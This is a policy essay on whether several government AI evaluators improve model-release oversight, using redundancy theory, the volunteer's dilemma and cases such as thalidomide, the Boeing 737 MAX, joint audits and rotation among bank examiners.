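### Who may block a release

Two evaluators will sometimes disagree, so governments also need a rule for what happens next. The table shows the results of three rules, using the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Dangerous models released, unrelated errors | Safe models stopped, unrelated errors | Dangerous models released, r = 0.5 | Safe models stopped, r = 0.5 |
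|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two may block | 4% | 19% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 1% | 28% | 5.5% |

If both evaluators must agree to block a model, adding the second makes a dangerous model more likely to be released, because one mistaken clearance is enough to release it.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of choosing projects when judges sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Letting either evaluator block a model creates a hierarchy in this sense, even if neither outranks the other, because the developer needs both approvals. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and a polyarchy rejects fewer good ones, so the better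 choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose again that 10 models in 100 are dangerous. Compared with a single evaluator, letting either of two evaluators block a release stops 1.6 more dangerous models and 8.1 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than stopping about five safe ones. If it does less, requiring both evaluators to agree before blocking is better than using one. So, ignoring its cost, a second evaluator as good as the first is useful under one rule or the other. The threshold is higher when dangerous models are rarer. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, letting either evaluator block is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than stopping about 56 safe ones.

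If r is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms, the extra catches and the extra false alarms both fall by half. The choice of rule stays the same, but the second team brings less benefit for the same salaries.

With more than two evaluators, governments can choose a rule between requiring every evaluator to approve a model and requiring only one to do so. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how many members must agree. If three evaluators with unrelated errors decide by majority, they release 10.4 percent of dangerous models and stop 2.8 percent of safe ones, both lower rates than a single evaluator's. They can get the same result with less work by calling in the third evaluator only when the first two disagree, which would happen for about 19 of 100 models if 10 were dangerous.

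When countries oversee AI separately, they often end up in effect needing unanimous agreement to block a model, though nobody chose that rule. Each country can block a model only in its own territory, which works well for local harms. But once a developer has published a model's weights in one country, people everywhere can download them. If ten countries each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, 89 percent of dangerous models would be cleared by at least one country. For risks that cross borders, governments therefore benefit most from separate judgements if they also agree that a warning from any one of them will delay release everywhere.

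### Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions

Overseers can share evidence, such as raw test results, software and accident reports, while withholding their conclusions until each has decided. Shared evidence usually makes each overseer's judgement more accurate. Sharing a conclusion steers the other overseers towards the same view and gives them little more that they could check.

Exchanging evidence and exchanging early verdicts can both make two institutes' errors more alike, so sharing helps only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added correlation. Suppose each institute misses 20 percent of dangerous models, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3 because they already use some of the same published tests. Then 8.8 percent of dangerous models get past both. If exchanging evidence lowers each institute's misses to 12 percent and raises the correlation to 0.5, 6.7 percent get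 past both. If they exchange early verdicts instead, so that each still misses 20 percent but the correlation rises to 0.8, 16.8 percent get past both, which is little better than the 20 percent one institute would miss alone.

These figures are invented. Sharing evidence can also make results worse. If the institutes' errors had been unrelated before they shared evidence, both would have missed only 4 percent, and the same exchange would have raised this to 6.7 percent. Pooling work too early is therefore most harmful for institutes with very different methods.

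They can avoid much of this loss if each institute tests the model and records a dated verdict before they exchange evidence. They then look for the cause of any disagreement and issue final verdicts, which may still differ. If one of them changes its mind, the dated record shows what persuaded it. This takes longer than a single joint test, which matters if the developer is about to release the model.

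### Can a second overseer make things worse?

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises the reasons: backups may fail together, people may neglect a task that others are also doing, and people may take more risks once they feel protected.

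An additional safeguard can also cause an accident. In an example from Downer, each engine on a plane has a 10 percent chance of failing during a flight, and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the plane. The plane can fly on one engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8 percent. With four, the plane almost never loses all its engines, but more engines can explode, so the chance of disaster rises to 3.9 percent. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with four.

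An AI institute that holds a copy of a dangerous model gives thieves another place to steal it from, and tests can go wrong, as one did at AISI. Sagan also worried that a larger guard force was more likely to include someone working for the attackers, and the same is true of a larger group with access to a model. But these dangers come from extra copies and tests, which a second judgement does not always need. A second institute can work on the developer's own secure computers, or review the first institute's records without touching the model. If it relies on those records, it will miss whatever they leave out.

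Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that a larger staff can protect itself better against a traitor. Two people can watch each other during dangerous work, as they do when handling nuclear weapons, but a very small team may be unable to do this.

Neglect is harder to prevent. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. Norman suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers. Earlier theory of redundancy could not account for this because, as Ting (2003) points out in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, it treated each agency's behaviour as fixed.

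Overseers would have to become very careless before two were no better than one. Suppose two evaluators would each miss 20 percent of dangerous models when working alone, and either can block a release. If their errors are unrelated, each would have to miss 45 percent before the pair did as badly as one careful evaluator. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 31 percent, so a much smaller drop in care would cancel the benefit of the second evaluator.

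In Sagan's own illustration, too, two guards are better than one. He assumes that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84 percent effective together, but six are useless. Bunn objects that nobody has data on how much guards really slacken. If each additional guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, five guards are the most effective number, at 92 percent together. Beyond five, effectiveness declines gradually, to about 85 percent with ten guards and 70 percent with fifteen.

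Bunn proposes settling the question with mock attacks on guard forces of different sizes. But the guards know when an exercise is under way, so they are probably more alert than usual. AI institutes could run a better experiment by planting flaws in a model. An organiser could tell some teams that another institute would check the same model and tell other teams that they were the only ones checking it, then compare how many flaws each group found.

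Extra risk-taking would come mostly from developers. A company might submit a model earlier, or with weaker safeguards, because it expected two institutes to catch any problem. There is little evidence that this would cancel the benefit of a second judgement. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing security force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Failures with a common cause could make additional guards harmful, and neglect wasted effort and made those failures worse. Extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire, though this result depends on the behaviour built into the simulation. Overseers could discourage developers from relying on them in this way by publishing the number of serious flaws in the models they receive.

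### Thalidomide

A famous case for a separate judgement is an American official's refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company was seeking permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the drug. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that it was already on sale in more than 20 countries. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that the FDA gave the application to its newest reviewer, Frances Kelsey, whose supervisors expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. The law favoured the company, because a drug gained approval automatically if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days.

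Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and kept refusing to approve it, despite constant pressure from the manufacturer, Merrell. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Merrell then withdrew its application.

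Kelsey demanded better evidence on thalidomide than other countries had demanded, and the delay gave time for the danger to emerge. She had not predicted the birth defects. Many of the mothers had taken the drug for morning sickness, a use that nobody had studied, as Global Health NOW reports. Some of the evidence that strengthened her doubts came from Britain, but the United States made its own decision. At the end of 1960 a doctor wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time, and Kelsey asked Merrell about it.

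When thalidomide went on sale, Britain, West Germany and some other countries did not yet require a regulator to review a drug's safety before it was sold. The drug's presence in so many countries therefore showed little more than that companies were selling it. Agreement among twenty regulators would have been a good reason to doubt Kelsey if each had examined the drug carefully before approving it. If the United States had automatically recognised foreign decisions, it would have adopted the other countries' mistake.

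The thalidomide case has two weaknesses as evidence for independence. First, Americans learned of the danger because people elsewhere had suffered from it, so if every country had waited, the birth defects might have taken longer to discover. Second, people remember Kelsey because the drug turned out to be harmful, but a fair test would also count the useful medicines that a lone regulator held back, since patients can die waiting for them.

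### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2012 Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of a new version of its 737. Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA left much of the work on American aircraft to the FAA. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

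The new plane had a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency did not receive adequate notice that this function was new or critical. EASA's engineers concentrated on the main changes they had heard about, including the engines, the wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. Both authorities approved the plane by March 2017.

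The FAA did not understand MCAS well enough either. It chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities examined the plane's certification. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because it knew too little about the function and had only "limited involvement", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The report also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did certification work. Two authorities had formally approved the plane, but they made almost the same errors on MCAS.

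In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing total deaths to 346. This time other authorities acted before the FAA. China grounded the model the day after the crash, EASA a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

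EASA then put about 20 experts on its own review for about 20 months. They asked Boeing and the FAA for information but drew their own conclusions. EASA's pilots flew the plane and tested failures in a simulator. Some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA found that Boeing had not justified its assumption that pilots would notice certain autopilot problems within half a second, so EASA assumed a full second when it set the minimum height for using the autopilot. It banned one type of precision approach because its tests of what happened when sensors failed were not good enough.

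Engineering News (2021) reports that EASA and the FAA required the same physical changes to the aircraft. EASA's review added operating limits, promises of further improvements from Boeing, and some assurance for passengers who no longer trusted the FAA. It also delayed the plane's return to service in Europe by about two months compared with the United States. The review was not fully separate, because EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests of one failure when the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

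The case is strong evidence that a second approval adds little when both authorities rely on the same incomplete description. It is weaker evidence that a fully independent European review would have prevented the crashes, because EASA would still have needed Boeing to describe the software and might have missed MCAS, as the FAA did. Ky has said that EASA will make its own assessment of American aircraft in future, according to Travel Weekly.

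Separate assessments can be expensive. When the FAA and its European counterpart reviewed the Boeing 747-400, they applied an identically worded rule on keeping backup wires apart, but the Europeans interpreted it more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process and built two versions of the plane. Downer attributes the disagreement to the lack of any clear measure of how far apart is far enough. The stricter design may have been safer or merely more expensive, and no one could tell which from the two regulators' opinions alone.

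### Euratom and the IAEA

Two groups of nuclear inspectors in Europe share much of their work but reach separate conclusions. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European Commission inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks many of the same sites on behalf of its members worldwide.

During the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that inspection by Euratom would amount to Western Europe inspecting itself. In 1973, the IAEA signed a compromise agreement with Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons. Under it, the IAEA takes Euratom's findings into account but must also make its own measurements and observations.

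For years the European Commission and the IAEA did a good deal of duplicate work. In 1992 they agreed to plan inspections together, share cameras and other equipment, and send only one inspector when one was enough. Each still evaluates the results for itself. The Commission decides whether plant operators have obeyed European law, and the IAEA tells its members whether it has found any sign that a country has diverted nuclear material.

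Their separate conclusions protect against some errors better than others. If a Commission official misreads a record, or a European government presses the Commission to overlook something, the IAEA can still reach a different verdict. But if a shared camera fails, both may miss the same theft. The IAEA reduces this risk by taking its own measurements, though this brings back some of the cost that sharing was meant to save.

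It is hard to tell how much the IAEA's separate conclusion adds to accuracy, because there is no known case of the IAEA catching a diversion of nuclear material that Euratom had missed. The arrangement may deter cheating, or nobody may have wanted to cheat. The separate conclusion is more clearly useful for legitimacy. The Soviet Union would not have accepted Europe's own assurance that no material had been diverted, just as China would be unlikely to accept a finding from American testers that an American model was safe.

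Two AI institutes could run each test once, on shared equipment, and write their verdicts separately. This would cost much less than two full sets of tests and would guard against misinterpretation and political pressure. The institutes could also repeat a random tenth of the tests with different tools to estimate how often the shared tests were wrong.

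## Shared responsibility, neglect and capture

A second evaluator adds something only if it does its share of the work, and each evaluator has a reason to leave work to the other. The company may find two evaluators harder to win over than one, or it may be able to choose the more lenient one.

### Why nobody does the check

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explains why members of a team slack when outsiders see only what they produce together. Suppose two institutes write one report and split the credit equally. An extra week of work by either would take effort worth 4 to that institute and add 6 to the report's value, but the institute would get only 3 in credit, so it doesn't do the work. A different split can't solve this, because each institute would need at least two thirds of the credit. Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who doesn't have to hand out exactly as much as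 the team produces. A parliament could, for example, cut both institutes' budgets after a poor report, so that an institute that slacked stood to lose more than its half of the missing value.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses a best-shot problem, in which one member's effort is enough for everyone. Suppose a check on a new model is worth 5 to each of two agencies, and whichever does it uses effort worth 4. An agency on its own would do the check, for a net gain of 1. With two agencies, each would rather gain the full 5 by letting the other do it, but if both wait, the check isn't done and neither gains anything.

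If the agencies make no arrangement and neither has a reason to go first, each has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the chance that an agency does the check. It gets 5 − 4 = 1 by doing the check and 5p on average by leaving it to the other. In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise both agencies would always make the same choice and at least one would regret it. So p is 0.2, and the chance that neither agency does the check is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, whereas a single agency would always do it.

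Adding agencies makes it slightly more likely that nobody does the check. The chance is 72 percent with three agencies and 78 percent with ten. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) shows that the risk of nobody acting also rises with group size when several members can volunteer but only one has to do the job.

The agencies can repair this by deciding in advance who does the check, who pays for it, or both.

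| Arrangement | Nobody does the check | Both do it | Average net benefit to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 64% | 4% | 1 |
| They split the cost of any check, but nobody is in charge | 16% | 36% | 1.8 |
| One is in charge and pays | 0% | 0% | 1 for that agency, 5 for the other |
| One is in charge and they split the cost | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The agency in charge has no reason to shirk, because it knows nobody else will step in. Splitting the cost is fairer and also pays for checks that neither agency would do alone. If a check cost 7 and was worth 5 to each agency, neither would pay for it alone, but both would gain by paying 3.5.

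Coordination matters less when checks cost little. If this check cost 1, each agency would do it with probability 0.8, and both would skip it only 4 percent of the time. Two institutes can safely run the same quick automated test without coordinating, but a laboratory trial that takes months needs to be assigned to one of them.

A second evaluator may catch dangerous models that the first missed, so the example is too pessimistic in assuming that a second check is worthless. But if each evaluator misses 20 percent of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, the second check catches only a fifth as many new ones as the first did. It would be worth 1 to each agency, so an agency that knew the first check had been done would not spend 4 on another. Governments that want two expensive examinations will probably have to order both.

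The 64 percent figure is not a forecast either. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. A higher cost made people less willing to volunteer only in the smallest groups, and willingness did not change steadily with group size, so the equilibrium was a poor predictor of their behaviour. Real agencies also talk to each other, and they differ from one another. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) report in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that groups with unequal members can avoid the problem. One likely reason is that everyone expects the member with the lowest cost to volunteer. Britain's AI Security Institute might take on that role without anyone appointing it, because its budget is much larger.

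### When two auditors sign one opinion

In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine a company's accounts and sign a single opinion. France has required listed companies to have joint audits since 1966.

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) models how much evidence auditors gather. It assumes that a big firm gathers evidence more cheaply than a small one and loses more, in lawsuits and reputation, if the accounts are wrong. In a simplified version, each unit of evidence saves the auditors 10 in expected losses. The first unit costs a big firm 1, the second 2, and so on, while a small firm pays twice as much for each. A firm stops gathering evidence when the next unit would cost that firm more than it would save that firm.

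| Auditors | Savings per unit for each | Evidence each gathers | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two big firms | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One big and one small firm | 7 and 3 | 7 and 1.5 | 8.5 |

Two big firms gather no more evidence than one, but at lower cost, because neither has to pay for the most expensive units of evidence. A big and a small firm together gather less than the big firm would alone, because the big firm puts in less effort and the small one doesn't make up the difference. Deng and colleagues find the same ranking in their full model. The European Commission had proposed pairing big and small firms to open up the audit market, which this result suggests would reduce the evidence gathered.

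The model leaves out the fixed costs of working together, which Deng and colleagues accept could make joint audits more expensive. It also leaves out pressure from the client. Supporters of joint audits think two firms are harder for managers to win over than one, while Danish critics worried that managers would play one firm off against the other.

Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*. Its rules never set a minimum share of the work for each auditor, and by the 1990s the work was often split unevenly. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* describes the extreme case, in which one firm did the whole audit while the other went to a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed. Danes called auditors who did this little "lunch auditors", though they were apparently not widespread. After a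 scandal at a listed company, parliament voted in 2001 to end the requirement, and by 2019, 98 percent of listed companies had a single auditor.

French joint auditors must come from separate firms, divide the work evenly and review each other's part. H2A, the French audit regulator, credits these rules and its own inspections with keeping most joint audits balanced. H2A is defending its own system, however, and *Joint Audits* (2018) found that more even splits in French audits were associated with lower quality and higher fees. The study inferred the split of work from the split of fees, and the two may not match. If the study is right, joint audits work better when one firm is clearly in charge than when two firms are equal partners.

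The evidence is mixed on whether two auditors do better than one. *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?* (Velte, 2017) reviewed 21 studies. Of the 11 on audit quality, eight found a benefit and three found none. But at least three of the eight, two in France and one in Kuwait, compared different pairings of joint auditors, so they don't show whether two auditors are better than one. Most studies of fees found that joint audits cost more. Exceptions included Danish audits in which the two firms were real equals.

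Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, which allows a closer comparison. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits there cost more and were no better by the usual measure, abnormal accruals. These are the part of reported profit not explained by cash or normal business, and a large figure may mean that managers have made the accounts look better than they should. Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, also found no difference in quality, and most of the Danish finance chiefs they surveyed hadn't noticed one. However, companies that kept two auditors after 2005 chose to do so, and may have differed from the rest.

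The best recent evidence in favour of joint audits comes from France. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) compared French companies with companies elsewhere in Europe. The French companies paid more for their audits, but the audits carried less risk of error, and the results for auditors' warnings that a company might not survive also suggested better quality. It is hard to separate the effect of a second auditor from other differences between France and the rest of Europe.

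Adding a second auditor fairly reliably raises the cost of an audit, but less reliably improves it. Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA's Call for a Joint Audit* cites a 2012 estimate that joint audits raise fees by 25 to 32 percent. Two complete audits would presumably cost nearly twice as much as one, so the firms must mostly divide the work. The record of joint audits is therefore evidence about shared work, and we can learn very little from it about two full examinations. AI institutes that publish joint findings could at least state which of them ran each test, so that readers can see whether one of them signed without doing much of the work.

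### Capture

A company can capture an official without bribery if the official hopes for a job there, depends on it for information, or gradually adopts its managers' point of view. Adding overseers can make capture harder or easier, depending on how many of them the company needs to win over.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that a government can protect itself by splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators, even if all are self-interested. As a rough illustration of part of the idea, suppose a developer would gain 10 by hiding a danger, and an official would want favours worth 6 to keep quiet. If only one official has to be silenced, the developer still gains 4. If two institutions each hold evidence that would expose the danger, the developer would have to provide favours worth 12, which is more than it would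 gain. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the benefit depends on regulators offering deals that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, separating regulation between two regulators reduces the profit that a company makes from knowing more than they do, but it also makes regulation less efficient. A government may accept the lost efficiency because its promises are easier to keep when no single regulator can renegotiate them.

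The protection disappears if the developer needs only one approval. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning over each of two overseers, and the chances are unrelated, it succeeds 9 percent of the time when it needs both approvals and 51 percent of the time when it needs only one.

### Examiners who took turns

American banks have long had some choice of regulator through their choice of a state or national charter (a licence to operate). Defenders of this system think competition between regulators trims needless rules and lets banks escape an overbearing regulator. Critics fear that regulators will compete by being lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical of its property appraisals and of a risky kind of mortgage.

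This choice also makes regulators hard to compare, since a lenient one may attract weak banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. A 1994 law led federal regulators to accept state examinations in place of their own, a form of mutual recognition. Federal and state examiners then took turns with many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law fixed the rotation in advance, so a bank in trouble couldn't arrange for the more lenient examiner to come that year.

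Examiners rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). From 1996 to 2010, according to the 2013 version of the paper, federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. Among downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so the average bank's rating repeatedly rose and fell.

The banks responded to federal examiners by holding more capital and reporting more bad loans. They made less profit in federal periods, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some began tidying their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, so the true gap between the two sets of examiners may be wider than the gap in their ratings.

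Leniency seems to have done harm. In states where the gap was wide, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of the government's rescue money, and the assets of troubled banks sold at bigger discounts. For a single bank, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40 percent higher chance of later becoming a "problem bank". This result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. The state comparisons use more objective measures, but lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2013 that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but changed this to "may adversely impact" by publication.

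State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about half, probably because state officials wanted to protect local jobs and credit. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

The evidence on capture is weaker than it looks. The 2012 draft said that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the later version found no support for corruption or for a revolving door between regulators and banks. Lenient states had fewer examiners who moved on to jobs in finance. The researchers treat such moves both as a sign of able examiners and as a test for the revolving door, but one number can't easily measure both. Examiners can also serve banks' interests without being corrupt,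 for example by going easy on them to save local jobs.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to the 2012 draft. It argued that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so nobody can credit a rating to one side, and that a harsher rating isn't necessarily correct (CSBS 2012). The second objection is sound and can't be answered from the ratings alone. The first is less damaging. Consultation should make the two sides' ratings more alike, yet a large difference remained, and it hardly changed when the researchers left out the larger banks that the two sides examined together.

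The most useful comparison for designing joint oversight is with the years before the rotation, when federal and state examiners both oversaw the banks in every cycle. After they began taking turns, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the scheme. Taking turns saved the banks and their examiners money, but the stricter examiner came half as often. Mutual recognition between AI institutes would carry the same risk if one of them were more lenient or worse staffed.

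### Four conditions for AI oversight

Several AI overseers are less likely to neglect their work or become lenient with developers if each risk has a named owner, one overseer leads each examination, disagreements become public, and developers can't choose who judges them.

When a specific body is named as responsible for a test, it can be held to account if the test doesn't happen. The EU AI Office comes close to this, because it alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The American and British institutes have no comparable responsibility. Both test models' hacking skills, and each could leave an expensive test to the other without breaking a promise. The international testing network divided some of its papers among its members, which is a sensible way to avoid duplicating research, but a shared guide to methods doesn't make any member responsible for monitoring a particular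 danger.

A lead overseer helps organise the work, but it is dangerous to let it be the only judge, as European regulators learned when they relied on American ones for the 737 MAX. Bank examiners have a workable compromise in which, according to CSBS, the lead agency in a joint examination manages the process and completes the report, while both sides decide the rating. If they can't agree, each may issue its own report and rating, though this is rare. In AI oversight, the EU AI Office leads within the Union, but there is no permanent lead between Washington and London. The White House's attempt in September 2026 to make British testers wait was about whose tests came first, when it would have been more useful to decide who is responsible for what.

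Publishing disagreements lets outsiders compare two overseers' work, so a lazy or lenient one risks embarrassment. Readers can compare the American center's and British institute's separate assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not their joint findings on Kimi K3. Since the American center no longer reports on how safely particular systems perform, outsiders can't count on being able to make such comparisons in the future. Overseers may have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they can usually say that they disagreed and how serious each thinks the danger is.

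Current arrangements fall furthest short of the last condition. A developer can refuse evaluation by either institute or any private evaluator, unless its model is open-weight. In Europe, a developer can't choose a more lenient enforcer than the AI Office, but it can keep a model off the European market.

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the choice of auditor could matter as much as the number of audits. Congress could have a public body assign auditors on a schedule fixed in advance, much as bank examiners were rotated. But the strictest auditor should do every audit of the most dangerous capabilities.

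## Working conditions for collaboration: findings from public administration

Naming a lead overseer and dividing up the tests doesn't guarantee that people from separate organisations will work well together. Researchers in public administration have studied this kind of collaboration for decades, mostly in fields such as river management, schools, policing and health care. Many have asked what makes people cooperate, but few have checked whether cooperation improved results.

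### Who has to be in the room

*Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008), the most influential account, defines "collaborative governance" more narrowly than shared work between overseers. The term applies to a formal forum that a public agency sets up and that includes members from outside government, such as companies, campaigners or residents. The members meet as a group and aim for consensus on a question of public policy or management. The agency may keep the final word, but it must give the others a real part in the decision, so a survey or focus group doesn't count.

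They contrast such forums with two older ways of making policy. In adversarial policymaking, interest groups fight and the winner takes what it can. In managerial policymaking, an agency's experts decide among themselves, perhaps after asking for comments.

Their definition would cover a forum in which the EU AI Office, developers and consumer groups wrote testing rules together, but not a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, since both are public bodies. Their evidence therefore applies most directly to overseers' work with companies and the public, and only by analogy to joint work between overseers.

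Ansell and Gash collected 137 cases from studies published in English, many of them American and many about disputes over land, water or wildlife. They had hoped to analyse the cases statistically, but couldn't because researchers had described them in such different terms and left out so much. Ansell and Gash instead built a model from 32 of the studies and revised it against three further batches of 30, 33 and 42. They admit that this took "a large element of art", and they disagreed about parts of the model until the last batch.

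The cases could not show whether collaboration works better than the two older ways, because very few of the studies measured results such as cleaner water. Most assessed whether participants had negotiated in good faith, reached consensus and liked the process. People can do all of that and still produce a bad rule, as the members of the whaling convention did when they set quotas.

### What keeps people at the table

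Ansell and Gash's model begins with three starting conditions: how unequal the participants are, what they stand to gain by taking part, and how they have treated each other in the past. Leadership and ground rules then shape the talks, which form a cycle. People meet face to face, begin to trust each other, commit themselves to the process, agree on what the problem is, and achieve a small success that makes the next round easier. The cycle can also run in reverse, with each disappointment making people more suspicious.

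From the model they derive ten conditional claims. The table paraphrases those about power, past conflict and alternative venues.

| Situation | What collaboration then needs |
|---|---|
| Some participants lack the staff, money or knowledge to take part properly | Deliberate help for the weaker ones |
| Participants could get what they want elsewhere, for example in court | A strong sense that they depend on each other |
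| They depend on each other only because no other venue is open | Advance work to make courts, legislators and officials respect the outcome |
| They have a history of hostility | Strong mutual dependence, or time and effort to build trust |
| Trust is low, but power is fairly equal and all have reasons to take part | A neutral mediator whom they all accept |
| Power is unequal, or some have little reason to take part | A leader from among them whom the others already respect |
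| Hostility is high and trust will take years | Early small successes, and if nobody can foresee any, it is better not to start |

The claims about alternative venues are probably the most useful for AI. In a Nevada dispute over a protected tortoise, serious collaboration began after a court refused to strike down the animal's emergency listing as endangered, which left opponents of the listing with no other venue. AI developers still have many. For example, if a state regulator invites them to help write its testing rules, but they expect Congress to override state AI laws, they can attend every meeting politely while they wait for Congress to act.

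In this account, trust matters less than mutual dependence. Bitter opponents sometimes collaborate well because a deadlock harms both, and friends may stop working together because each finds it easier to act alone. The American and British testing institutes depend on each other to some degree. The United States has more of the leading developers, and Britain's AISI has much more money than the American center. Each government therefore loses something if the other withdraws, though the United States can block access to models much faster than Britain can build up pressure in return.

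Given the claims about hostility, the United States and China might do best to start with something small that can succeed soon. The AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 could provide that early success if they used it even once to clear up a false alarm. It could also become an early failure if one government called and the other didn't answer.

Leaders of a collaboration have to look neutral while also helping weaker participants, and stronger ones may take that help for bias. The ground rules involve similar compromises. Requiring consensus protects small members, but it can produce a rule so weak that nobody objects to it, or no rule at all. Deadlines stop talks from going on forever, but they may cut off needed discussion.

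Ansell and Gash conclude that collaboration is probably a poor choice when an agency has to decide quickly. They add that time spent reaching agreement at the start can save time during implementation. Testers have only weeks before a model goes on sale, so two AI institutes working together should agree in advance on their methods, secrecy rules and procedure for disagreements.

### Conditions that change midway

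A later framework, *An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance* (Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh, 2012), drops the requirement for participants from outside government. It includes work between public agencies, between levels of government, and in groups that no government started, so it easily covers joint testing by two national institutes. However, its definition has a flaw because it refers to a purpose "that could not otherwise be accomplished". Taken literally, this excludes every collaboration that turned out to be unnecessary, which are the ones a government would most like to recognise in advance.

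Emerson and colleagues distinguish the wider setting from four factors that prompt people to collaborate: a leader who can find resources, incentives that matter to the participants, a need for one another, and uncertainty that nobody can resolve alone. At least one must be present for a collaboration to begin, and having more of them makes it more likely. AI testing involves a lot of uncertainty, and institutes have more reason to ask each other for help when they don't know exactly how to measure a dangerous skill.

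In the framework, three things reinforce each other once people are working together. The first is the process in which participants learn each other's interests, define the problem, deliberate and decide. This process builds the second, trust and commitment, and the third, the procedures, knowledge and money the group needs to act. Emerson and colleagues think participants can have different goals and values as long as they understand and respect each other's positions. This is a more realistic standard for AI overseers than shared goals, because their governments may never agree about how much risk to accept.

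They also treat the political setting as something that surrounds a collaboration throughout its life, whereas Ansell and Gash had listed it among the starting conditions. An election or a new law can upset a group that has worked well for years. The White House's attempt in September 2026 to make British testers wait was a disturbance of this kind, even though the two institutes' staff may have trusted each other as much as ever.

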